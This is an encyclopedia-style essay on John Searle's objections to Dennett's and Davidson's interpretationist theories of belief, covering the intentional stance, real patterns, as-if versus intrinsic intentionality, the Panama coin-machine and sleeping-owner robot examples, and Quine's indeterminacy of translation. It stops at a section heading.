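# Searle's objections to interpretationism about mental states

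## What interpretationism says about belief

Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the theory in the philosophy of mind that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. A woman who takes an umbrella from the stand believes that it is raining if the interpretation that makes best sense of what she does includes that belief, and no further fact about her is needed. The theory's best-known defender was the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs predicts its behaviour well. John Searle thought that this confused having a belief with being describable as if one had it. Most early examples in the dispute involved people, animals and chess computers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now used as examples too, because their users naturally talk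 about what the models know and think.

### Intentionality

A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and it is always about something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a misleading term because it has no special connection with intending to act. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate it in *Intentionality* by noting that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that aboutness distinguishes everything mental from everything physical, and many later philosophers have tried to explain how a physical thing such as a brain could have it.

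Aboutness is an unusual relation because a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. People have believed in Poseidon, but nobody can sit on a chair that doesn't exist. It also matters how a thought picks out its object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever anybody thinks. But a man may hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will.

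Sentences, maps and films are about things too. The ink marks that spell "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who know of him use them as a sentence. This is derived intentionality, which a thing has only because minds use or interpret it. Many philosophers infer that minds must have a more basic kind, original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's use or interpretation. Dennett and Haugeland name Searle as one of these philosophers, but they think the most promising course is to deny that mental states have original intentionality. Much of the later quarrel stems from this disagreement.

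### Three ways of predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. One method is to establish the machine's exact physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett called this the physical stance. It would work in principle, though he thought it pointless to try with a computer. People mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't do anything because it isn't plugged in.

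Someone taking the design stance ignores the hardware. A player who has the program can work out the machine's reply by following the instructions by hand, assuming the machine runs as designed. Most of us take the same stance toward an alarm clock when we predict that it will ring at seven without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complex by 1971 for even their designers to predict in this way. A player can still predict the computer's move by working out which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the computer has about the board. This is the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It assumes that the machine is well designed and will function as designed, so the prediction can fail if either assumption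 is false. The player doesn't need to know anything about the wiring or the code. Dennett added that one person can take all three stances toward the same machine, as its opponent, redesigner and repairman.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure in more detail. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. She starts by assuming that it believes everything its beliefs imply and never holds contradictory beliefs, then weakens these assumptions where it falls short. Next she works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to attribute belief in all the truths relevant to the agent's interests that its experience so far has made available. A man in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but the predictor attributes no belief about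 it to him unless it interests him. A false belief needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A drinker who mistakenly believes there is a snake on the barstool also believes, correctly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is close by and that he seems to see a snake.

The predictor attributes desires by a parallel rule, assuming that the agent wants what it ought to want. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the agent believes to be the best means of getting these things. Speech lets the predictor attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could credit a diner with wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless he had asked for them. Finally, the predictor works out what an agent with these beliefs and desires ought to do, and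 predicts that the agent will do it.

The 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and a piece of cheese at the one on its right. We assume that the mouse has noticed both, wants to eat and wants to avoid danger, so we predict that it will go right. We do not need to know anything about mouse brains or this mouse's training to make the prediction.

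Every step of the method involves an "ought", because the predictor works out what it would be rational to believe, want and do in the agent's position and assumes the agent will come close. The predictions are seldom exact. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal and perhaps half a dozen have some merit, so the stance narrows the options without always identifying the move the player will make. It also works on a wide range of things. Dennett's list includes people, birds, clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once described to him as always wanting the best path to the ground but sometimes being fooled into taking the second best.

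### From a useful method to a thesis about belief

Nobody objects to an electrician talking like this, because taking the intentional stance toward a thing to predict it commits the speaker to nothing about what the thing is really like inside. Dennett wrote in 1971 that his definition of an intentional system does not imply that such systems really have beliefs and desires, only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. A chess player who dislikes the word "belief" can speak of the computer's information store instead, and her calculations will be the same. She can also refuse to take the stance at all, but then she will lose to the computer.

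By 1981 he was defending something much stronger. Any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well, Dennett now claimed, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He went on to say what it takes to believe some particular thing, and his two statements together give the interpretationist biconditional. Here S is any system and p is any proposition, such as the proposition that there is milk in the fridge:

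> S believes that p if and only if (a) the intentional stance predicts S's behaviour reliably and over a wide range of cases, and (b) the most predictive interpretation of S includes the belief that p.

The biconditional makes interpretability both sufficient and necessary for belief. It is sufficient because any system that meets (a) and (b) believes that p, and needs no particular biology, inner experience or special history to do so. It is necessary because nobody has a belief that would be missing from every good interpretation of what they do. Dennett also claims that being predictable in this way is all there is to believing. This is stronger than saying that the two always occur together, since every creature with a heart might also have kidneys, and having a heart would still be different from having kidneys. Searle objects to this claim about what belief is, so someone who accepts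 all his objections can still use the intentional stance.

A natural worry about the thesis is that it makes belief depend on who is looking. Dennett introduced the term "interpretationism" for a crude view of that kind, on which asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether he has style or talent. He contrasted it with an equally crude realism, on which it is like asking whether someone has caught a virus. His own view takes something from each. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

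Dennett defended this with an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the motions of particles, and they never think of us as having beliefs. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they correctly predict the movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. They do not notice that countless other finger movements and sounds, made by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market because they too would have placed that order. According to Dennett, the Martians have missed a regularity in the world.

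Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs to a thing yield predictions we did not already have. This rules out a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move, but we already knew that. Thermostats barely qualify. A thermostat might have half a dozen "beliefs", but they are hardly about heat, since the same device connected to other equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes that could spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition would leave fewer other roles it could fill and make the interpretation of its inner states more definite. Dennett finds no point in this process at which real belief suddenly begins. He thinks the difference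 between the thermostat and a human being is enormous, but still one of degree.

### Belief as instrument and as pattern

Interpretationists disagree about how real beliefs are. The most deflationary view treats belief talk as a useful instrument, like a simplified model in engineering. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, collects passages from Dennett's earlier work that suggest this view, including one that treats beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action. Stich also retells Dennett's story of two robots built to match a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary. Sally produces the same outputs from the same inputs by a quite different method, with different delays and slips. We can predict Ruth's and Sally's everyday actions equally well by ascribing Mary's beliefs to them. We therefore learn nothing from these ascriptions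 about how any of the three works inside, except that something there produces this sort of behaviour.

An instrumentalist of this kind has trouble asserting the biconditional in earnest, because a fiction is not something a system has in the fullest sense. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) set out a middle position that suits the thesis better. He started from six black-and-white images, which he called frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which gives five black bars, and then adding random noise. The noise levels were 1, 10, 25, 25, 33 and 50 per cent, and the frame with 50 per cent looks like pure static.

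Dennett's test for whether the bar-code pattern is really there in a frame comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, for whom a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. The cleanest frame can be described in far fewer bits by giving the bar-code rule and listing the few dots that break it. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The pattern therefore needs no actual observer, although it is by nature something a suitable observer could pick up.

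Dennett gives no bit counts for the noisy frames, but we can calculate them with standard information theory. If noise flips each dot independently with probability e, the best code for the exceptions takes on average about 900 × H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). That is about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent, 730 at 25 per cent and 823 at 33 per cent, plus a short statement of the rule. At 50 per cent, the exceptions take the whole 900 bits, and the rule saves nothing. So the pattern survives a great deal of noise, but an observer gains steadily less from using it as the noise increases.

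Dennett moved from patterns of dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell is on or off and a single rule fixes what happens next. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could exist in this grid as an arrangement of on the order of 10¹³ cells, and such a computer could play chess. Someone could predict its next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand rounds, but someone who had recognised it as a chess player could instead ask what White's best move is. Dennett thinks we save about as much effort every day. We can easily predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at him, but it would be hopeless to do so by following the light into his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

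On this account, beliefs are as real as the imperfect pattern that belief talk captures. Dennett called this position mild realism. It leaves open what in the brain produces the pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentences in an inner code, a language of thought, and that everyday talk of belief succeeds because it tracks these sentences. Dennett had already separated the claim that the pattern exists in behaviour, which he regarded as confirmed beyond reasonable doubt, from the claim that a matching pattern of inner states produces it. He thought the second claim was a promising hypothesis that could turn out false without showing that beliefs don't exist.

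### Davidson's radical interpreter

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) came to a similar view from the study of language. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker with no dictionary, no bilingual helper and no prior knowledge of what the speaker thinks, a task he called radical interpretation. The interpreter seeks a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The theory has to build such statements from the parts of sentences, since speakers with finite minds understand sentences they have never met. The interpreter's evidence is what people say and the circumstances in which they say it. She sees German speakers point at fresh snow and say "Schnee ist weiss", and she infers that the whiteness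 of the snow causes them to hold the sentence true.

Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, describe a circle in the inference. The interpreter can't know what a speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or know what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. Davidson's solution was to hold one of the two fixed while studying the other. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is, by her own standards, largely consistent and largely right about his surroundings. Suppose a man says "Das ist Schnee" whenever he stands in front of a lawn. He might have bizarre beliefs about snow, but under charity the interpreter first tries the hypothesis that he uses "Schnee" to mean grass. Once she has interpreted most of his language, she can begin to find real mistakes against that background.

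Davidson held that charity is part of what interpretation is, not a policy an interpreter can decline. On his view, a creature that nobody could interpret as mostly rational and mostly right would therefore have no beliefs. This is close to Dennett's instruction to attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have. In 1991 Dennett grouped himself with Davidson, because both look for the pattern of belief in an agent's observable behavior.

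Davidson and Dennett disagreed about what to say when two interpretations fit equally well. Davidson compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different ways. Dennett thought the interpretations could differ more deeply. Two observers might each have a compact and reliable account of a woman's beliefs, with each account occasionally failing, and still make opposite predictions about whether she will take her own life. Neither account need be more accurate in the long run. Dennett held that both accounts would then describe real patterns, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the correct list of her beliefs.

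### Searle's own position

Searle believed that there is always such a deeper fact, and that it lies in the brain. On his view, which he called biological naturalism, processes among neurons cause beliefs, pains and perceptions. These states are themselves features of the brain, much as liquidity is a feature of water caused by the behaviour of its molecules. Beliefs caused in this way have what Searle called intrinsic intentionality, meaning that they are about their objects whatever any observer says or thinks. He thought that an artefact with the same causal powers as the brain would also have a mind, even if it were not made of living tissue, and he called the brain itself a kind of machine. But he denied that running a program could ever be enough. A program specifies operations on symbols by their shape alone, and in his view such operations cannot make the symbols mean anything to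 the system that handles them. He illustrated this with the Chinese Room, an imagined case in which a man follows rules for manipulating characters he cannot read.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program of the kind Searle had in mind, though nobody wrote its rules by hand. It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results are the network's activations. The fixed numbers used in the calculation are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the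 token that actually came next more probable. Developers usually then train the model further, on sample conversations and on scores for its answers, so that it acts as an assistant instead of just continuing text. In ordinary use the weights no longer change. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete. The text the network can draw on at each step, including any instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation, is its context. A model may therefore answer that Paris is the capital of France because of how training set its weights, or because a document in its context contains that fact.

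## Searle's distinction between real and as-if belief

Searle first made his objection in response to a claim about thermostats. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) replied that, if we take this seriously, the piece of metal on the wall that controls the heating has beliefs in the same sense as our husbands, wives and children. The paper's main target was the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things, which Searle attacked with the Chinese Room. But McCarthy's remark is close to Dennett's view, and most of Searle's objections to it apply to interpretationism in general.

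### Thirsty men, thirsty lawns and French sentences

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle explained his distinction by comparing three sentences about thirst, which Jafarov quotes in *Intentionality and Perception* (2019). A man who has had nothing to drink all day says that he is thirsty. He wants water, and would want it even if nobody noticed or described his desire, so the desire has intrinsic intentionality.

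A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty after a week without water is speaking figuratively about its capacity to absorb water. Searle calls such cases as-if intentionality. The label is slightly misleading, because he thinks the lawn has no intentionality at all, not even a weak or borrowed kind.

Searle's remaining example is the French sentence "j'ai grand soif", which means "I am very thirsty". It really has this meaning, and translating it as a remark about the weather would be wrong. But it gets its meaning from French speakers, so its intentionality is derived.

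An adding machine can illustrate both derived and as-if intentionality. When it prints "4", the numeral has derived intentionality, since it stands for four because we use numerals that way. When we say that the machine knows how to add, Searle thinks we are ascribing only as-if intentionality to something that has no knowledge, as a gardener does when she says her lawn is thirsty.

Searle had already named the distinction in 1980, in a reply to his commentators called "Intrinsic Intentionality". There he contrasted intrinsic intentionality with observer-relative ascriptions, which are ways of speaking about things that play a part in our activities but have no mental states. Set out in order, his argument against treating interpretability as belief is this:

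1. People have beliefs, and their beliefs are about things whatever any observer says or thinks.
2. We also ascribe beliefs to things that have none, such as doors and thermostats, because it is natural or convenient to talk as if they had them.
3. A theory of the mind must explain what separates the things that have beliefs from the things that don't, and the difference must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise anyone could make hurricanes mental, or people non-mental, by deciding to treat them that way.
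4. Our success in treating something as if it had beliefs does not mark this difference, because we can succeed with things of both sorts.
5. So having a belief cannot consist in being describable as having it, however well the description works.

Dennett can accept much of this. Jafarov quotes a passage in which Dennett distinguishes systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat as if they had them. He also doesn't think anyone could turn a hurricane into a believer by deciding to treat it as one. But he disagrees with the fourth step. He thinks that if the stance succeeds well enough, over a wide enough range of behaviour, its success does distinguish real belief from as-if belief.

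### Why we talk about doors as if they had minds

People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thought such talk comes easily to us because we extend our own intentionality in the things we make. Someone built the door to let people through, and we describe its workings in terms of that purpose. He thought this explanation gives us no reason to believe that the door really knows anything.

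Searle's explanation works for doors and thermostats, but not for the lightning that Dennett's electrician talked about, since nobody makes lightning for a purpose. An interpretationist can explain the door and the lightning in the same way: both have a little of the regularity that people have much more of, so words that describe people also apply to them to a small degree. Searle may still be right about doors, but his account of why we talk this way gives little support to his view of what such talk means.

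Searle accepted that behaviour is good evidence of mental states. He thought we ascribe mental states to apes, monkeys and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, noses and skin. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind until we found out how it worked. But he distinguished evidence for a mental state from the state itself, as a doctor distinguishes a rash from measles. When critics asked how he knew that other people had minds, he replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds.

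Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, objects that on this view nothing an AI system could do would convince Searle that it had intentionality, so no experiment could settle the question. The objection is fair as far as behaviour goes, but Searle did leave open the empirical question of whether something other than neurons could have the same effects. He compared this to asking whether a substance chemically different from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Botanists can test for photosynthesis because they know what it produces. Allen points out that Searle never identifies the properties of the brain that matter for intentionality, so an experimenter would not know what to look for.

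### Running water and McCarthy's reply

Searle thought that anyone who gave up the distinction between real and as-if belief would have to accept that everything has a mind. In a passage from 1990 that Jafarov quotes, he argued that everything follows the laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, and that we can describe anything regular as if it were obeying a rule or carrying out a plan. His best-known example is water running downhill, which behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom and picking the easiest way around each rock. If behaving this way were enough for having a mind, water would have one, and so would everything else.

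Searle had made a similar point in 1980 about his stomach, which takes in food, changes it and passes something out. An observer could describe the food as information and the stomach as processing it. Searle thought any theory of the mind with this result would fail, because the theory was supposed to explain how minds differ from livers and thermostats.

McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he denied holding that all machinery has beliefs, and listed telephones, light switches and calculators among the things he had not meant. Searle had stretched McCarthy's 1979 remark, which was about most machines "capable of problem solving performance", by applying it to most of the machines in the room.

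McCarthy's rule was that we may usefully ascribe beliefs to a system only if somebody's knowledge of it is best expressed that way. Thermostats sometimes qualify. An adult can tell a child that the thermostat will switch off the furnace if someone holds a candle under it, because the flame tricks it into believing that the room is too warm. The child learns how to work the device using ideas she already has, without seeing inside it. McCarthy compared such simple cases to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if all sets were empty or had only one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be awkward. He likewise thought a formal theory of belief should cover thermostats, even though they aren't what makes the theory worth having.

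The requirement Dennett used to exclude the lectern also excludes water. Anyone who knows that water runs down the steepest slope open to it learns nothing more from hearing that it wants to reach the bottom. The mental description can even mislead her, because a hiker who wanted to reach the valley would climb a low bank to get out of a hollow, but water stays in the hollow until the hollow fills. Jafarov concludes that Searle's charge against Dennett is unfair, and he is right insofar as the charge is that Dennett's view would give everything a mind.

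Searle can still object that McCarthy's wording makes the ascription of belief depend on what somebody knows. The child may best express what they know about the thermostat by saying what it thinks, while the engineer who installed it can say that a switch opens when the coil reaches a certain temperature. The same thermostat would then qualify as having beliefs when the child talks about it but not when the engineer does, which is what Searle means by calling belief observer-relative.

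Dennett's version avoids the problem because it doesn't refer to any particular person. His test for real patterns is how much shorter a description in terms of beliefs is than other descriptions. For a thermostat it is almost no shorter, since an engineer can describe nearly everything the device does in one sentence without mentioning beliefs, but nobody has a comparable sentence for a person.

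A deeper difficulty is that both rules limit which things we should ascribe beliefs to, but neither shows that the remaining things really have them. Searle can reply that even the best available way of expressing what we know about something may be a metaphor. He also didn't need the water example, since he thought the thermostat was enough to make his case. For him, the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and a theory that denies this is false. He admitted that he was asserting this without argument.

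Searle tried to make the distinction more persuasive by listing what a real belief involves. It has a content that could be true or false, and it is supposed to fit the world, unlike a desire, which the world is supposed to fit. It can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. A thermostat lacks most of these features. But an interpreter could find most of them in behaviour. For example, people with weak beliefs refuse to bet on them, and dogmatic people ignore evidence against theirs. So the list shows that a thermostat has little in common with a believer, which Dennett also accepts, but it doesn't show that a believer needs anything more than a sufficiently rich pattern of behaviour.

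### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett also argued, against Searle, that human intentionality is itself derived, so humans have no intrinsic kind that machines lack. Dennett and Haugeland introduce the argument with a soft-drink machine made in the United States. It contains a device that accepts American quarters and rejects other objects. When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a physical state they call Q.

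The device makes mistakes. Some worthless metal slugs put it into state Q, and it occasionally rejects a good quarter. Better engineering could catch more slugs, though no detector would be foolproof. But when we call these cases mistakes, we assume that Q is supposed to occur only with quarters. Physically, the device may respond to certain slugs just as reliably as to quarters. It counts as a quarter detector that slugs can fool, rather than a detector of quarters and slugs, only because the people who designed, own and use it intend it to detect quarters.

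Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines cannot tell American quarters from the quarter-balboas issued between 1966 and 1984, which American mints struck from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but it is now correct to accept a quarter-balboa and a mistake to accept an American quarter. When the first quarter-balboa drops in, the machine might be misidentifying it as a quarter from force of habit after ten years in America, or it might be identifying it correctly.

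Dennett's answer depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, state Q means nothing until somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. A counter that still shows all the coins the machine accepted in America makes no difference. Examining the machine's insides could not settle what Q means, because a machine built to order for Panama might be physically identical apart from its history.

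Believers in intrinsic intentionality can agree with all of this, since they think the machine has only derived intentionality. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Dennett imagines a planet exactly like Earth except that the animals that look like horses belong to a different species, which he calls schmorses. Someone moves Jones there without his knowing it and shows him a schmorse. Searle and his allies think there must be a fact about whether Jones then falsely believes that he sees a horse or has a true belief about a schmorse. Dennett thinks Jones is only a more sophisticated coin machine. On his view, Jones's history and surroundings may settle what his state means, but if they don't, nothing further inside him does.

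The example makes the disagreement clear, but it gives Dennett's opponents little reason to change their minds. Searle could say that Jones takes the animal to be the same kind he used to see at home, so his belief is false. An interpreter who knew where Jones came from would probably agree. To show that there is no deeper fact, Dennett needs a further reason to think that Jones and the machine are alike in the relevant way. He tried to provide that reason with another imagined case.

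### The robot and its sleeping owner

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to look after it. You could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and look for new sources of energy. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans as circumstances change. It may have to compete or ally with other people's robots, and it may take up projects you never thought of.

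On the view Dennett is attacking, the robot has no intentionality of its own, however clever it becomes, because it is an artefact and any purposes it has come from you. Dennett replies that we are in the same position. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living bodies as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't act quickly or knowledgeably, so natural selection has produced bodies and brains that do it for them. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes Dennett's conclusion that our intentionality comes from that of our genes, which he calls the "Unmeant Meaners". In the joint article, Dennett applies this to a shopping list. If you remember the list instead of writing it down, whatever stores it in your brain has exactly the same status as ink on paper.

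Searle would probably answer, as Jafarov does on his behalf, that Dennett uses "derived" in two different senses. A French sentence gets its meaning from people who mean something when they use it, whereas natural selection doesn't mean anything and genes have no purposes to pass on to us. Selection favoured ancestors whose brains produced beliefs, just as it favoured mammals that produced milk. Searle compared intentionality to lactation, and nobody thinks a cow's milk is less its own because the ability to make it evolved.

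If our intentionality derives from genes that only behave as if they had purposes, Dennett asked, how can the literal kind depend on a metaphorical one? He took this as a reason to give up the distinction between the two kinds. Jafarov thinks the puzzle disappears once we stop treating an evolutionary cause as though it were a speaker giving meaning to a word.

This answers the claim that our thoughts are derived in just the same way as our books and maps, but it doesn't show that the robot's intentionality is derived. Three centuries into the journey, some state inside the robot registers a source of fuel ahead. The owner is asleep, never foresaw this source and has never used the state as a sign of anything. If the state is about the fuel, it must be because of its role in guiding the robot. In this respect the owner's relation to the robot is more like natural selection's relation to us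 than a speaker's relation to a sentence. Having a cause outside us doesn't make our intentionality derived, so having an outside cause can't be enough to make the robot's derived either. Searle would have to say that the robot has only as-if intentionality. Since he could no longer support this by pointing out that somebody built the robot, he would need his separate argument that no program can produce real intentionality.

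Nanay criticises Dennett on biological grounds. If human intentionality derives from natural selection, then selection must at least partly explain it, but some philosophers of biology deny that selection can explain such traits. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates organisms. Suppose a female animal is born with a useful new trait and passes it on to her daughter, while the mother's brother, who lacks the trait, dies young. The daughter has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death had no influence on that.

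Karen Neander replied that selection can help explain traits if it is cumulative, with each round adding to the results of earlier ones. Nanay thinks that Dennett needs Neander to be right, and that her position looked like the weaker one when he wrote. He grants that Dennett only has to explain why human beings in general have intentionality, not why any particular person does. If selection turned out not to explain our beliefs, that would not establish Searle's view, because it would still be an open question whether having beliefs consists in being interpretable.

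### Haugeland's attempt to agree with both

John Haugeland had helped Dennett argue against original intentionality, but later, in *Understanding*, he set out to agree with both Dennett and Searle about intentionality. He warned that this would require giving up some of their less important intuitions and introducing ideas that neither had used. His other work suggests the kind of idea he had in mind. He had long held that the trouble with computers is that they don't care about anything, and he came to think that a creature has genuine intentionality only if it holds itself to standards and getting things wrong matters to it. On such a view, Dennett can be right that belief is not a hidden ingredient in the brain even if thermostats and chess computers have no beliefs, as Searle held.

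It isn't obvious how anyone could tell whether getting things wrong matters to a creature. Allen offers a more modest condition that researchers could investigate. He suggests that an inner state is intentional if the system that has it can distinguish what the state represents from how things really are. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because if someone twists its coil by hand, it reacts exactly as it does to a change in temperature and can't discover the difference. People do meet it, since they can distrust what they see and check it by touch.

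Allen also reports that low-ranking male vervet monkeys shut in with an infant behaved less aggressively when its mother was watching through clear glass than when a metal sheet or a one-way mirror hid her. When the females came out, they treated the males more or less aggressively depending on what they had been able to see. After a few such experiences, males in a cage with a one-way mirror spent more time inspecting the mirror than dealing with the infant.

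Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and the males may only have learned to associate mirrors with trouble. But it shows how one might distinguish a believer from a thermostat by what each can do, without first deciding whether either has intrinsic intentionality. Searle would not accept the test as sufficient, since a programmer could write a program that checks one sensor against another.

### What "intrinsic" means

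Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle gives "intrinsic" too many meanings, and identifies three. A property may be intrinsic because a thing's lower-level properties determine it, as with the liquidity of water, or because we can define it in a certain vocabulary, such as that of physics. Most often, Searle means that the property is real, as opposed to as-if, derived or observer-relative. Whether Searle begs the question against Dennett depends on which of these he means.

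If "intrinsic" means determined by lower-level properties, Searle does not beg the question, but the word does not distinguish his examples. The roots and soil of a lawn determine how much water it can absorb, and the wiring of a thermostat determines how well the intentional stance works on it. Searle could say that the brain alone determines what a person's beliefs are about, whereas the meaning of state Q depends on things outside the machine. That would be a substantial claim about the brain, and Dennett's story about Jones challenges it. Searle would have to defend it with evidence or further argument, because the examples of the thirsty man and the thirsty lawn do not support it.

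If "intrinsic" means real, Dennett can agree with all the examples. He thinks that the man is really thirsty and the lawn isn't, and that the pattern in the man's behaviour needs no actual observer. To use the examples against interpretationism, Searle would have to assume that a real belief is something more than a pattern that an interpreter could find, which is the point in dispute.

If the sense that concerns definition meant definable in the vocabulary of physics, it would exclude beliefs themselves, since Searle says we define a belief by its content. He needs it to mean definable without mentioning observers. Money doesn't meet that condition, because we can't explain what it is without mentioning people who accept it in payment. Searle thinks we can explain what a belief is without mentioning anyone who might interpret the believer, and interpretationists think we can't. So if he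 uses his claim as a premise, he is just denying their theory. He needs an independent reason to accept it, and he thinks each of us has one, because we know what we mean by our own words without having to interpret ourselves.

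## The argument from first-person knowledge of meaning

Searle developed this argument in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), against the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), who wanted a theory of meaning based only on publicly observable facts. Searle thought Quine had unintentionally shown that no such theory could be true. If public behaviour is all there is to meaning, nothing settles whether I mean rabbit or undetached rabbit part when I say "rabbit". But I know that I mean rabbit, so there must be more to meaning than behaviour.

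### Quine's rabbits

Quine imagined a linguist translating a completely unknown language, the situation from which Davidson later developed radical interpretation. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist asks him "Gavagai?" in other situations, and he agrees whenever she would agree to "Rabbit?", so she translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the evidence fits "undetached rabbit part" and "rabbit stage" equally well.

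The linguist could point to the animal's ears, then to its tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, he seems not to be talking about parts, since the ears and the tail are different parts. But to ask the question, she had to translate some native expression as "is the same as", and it might mean "belongs to the same animal as". In that case, he could be talking about parts after all, and his answer would still be correct. Quine thought a translator could always make compensating changes like this, so whole translation manuals could conflict while each fits everything the speaker is disposed to say.

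Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, imagines two linguists with different translation manuals who spend an evening talking to the same native speaker. The conversation goes well, but afterwards one linguist thinks it was about religion and the other about particle physics. Gregory admits he is exaggerating, but thinks some conflict of this kind would remain.

Quine thought there was no fact of the matter about what the speaker means. Hossein Khani explains in *Quine and First-Person Authority* that Quine took the rival translations to be compatible with all the physical facts, including any the linguist has missed. Quine called this the indeterminacy of translation and applied it to our own language too. If we translated an English sentence into the native language with one manual and back with another, a remark about rabbits could become a remark about their parts.

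Searle's argument against him has five steps:

1. Suppose that meaning consists entirely in dispositions to utter sounds in response to stimulation of the nerve endings.
2. My dispositions fit the hypothesis that I mean undetached rabbit part as well as they fit the hypothesis that I mean rabbit.
3. So there is no fact about which of these I mean.
4. But there is such a fact, because I know that I mean rabbit.
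5. So meaning does not consist entirely in such dispositions.

Quine accepted the first three steps and regarded the third as a discovery about meaning. Searle thought the third step was absurd, so he rejected the first.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected to Quine differently, pointing out that evidence in physics also fits rival theories, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about electrons. McGinn makes a similar point in *Determinacy of Translation*. He thinks we have as little reason to suspect other people of using "rabbit" for undetached rabbit parts as to expect the next electron we observe to be positively charged. According to *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a university course handout, Searle thought Chomsky had misread Quine. Chomsky's comparison assumes that there are psychological facts behind the behaviour, which Quine had excluded from the start. Searle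 therefore relied on what each of us knows about our own case.

### Taking the mother tongue at face value

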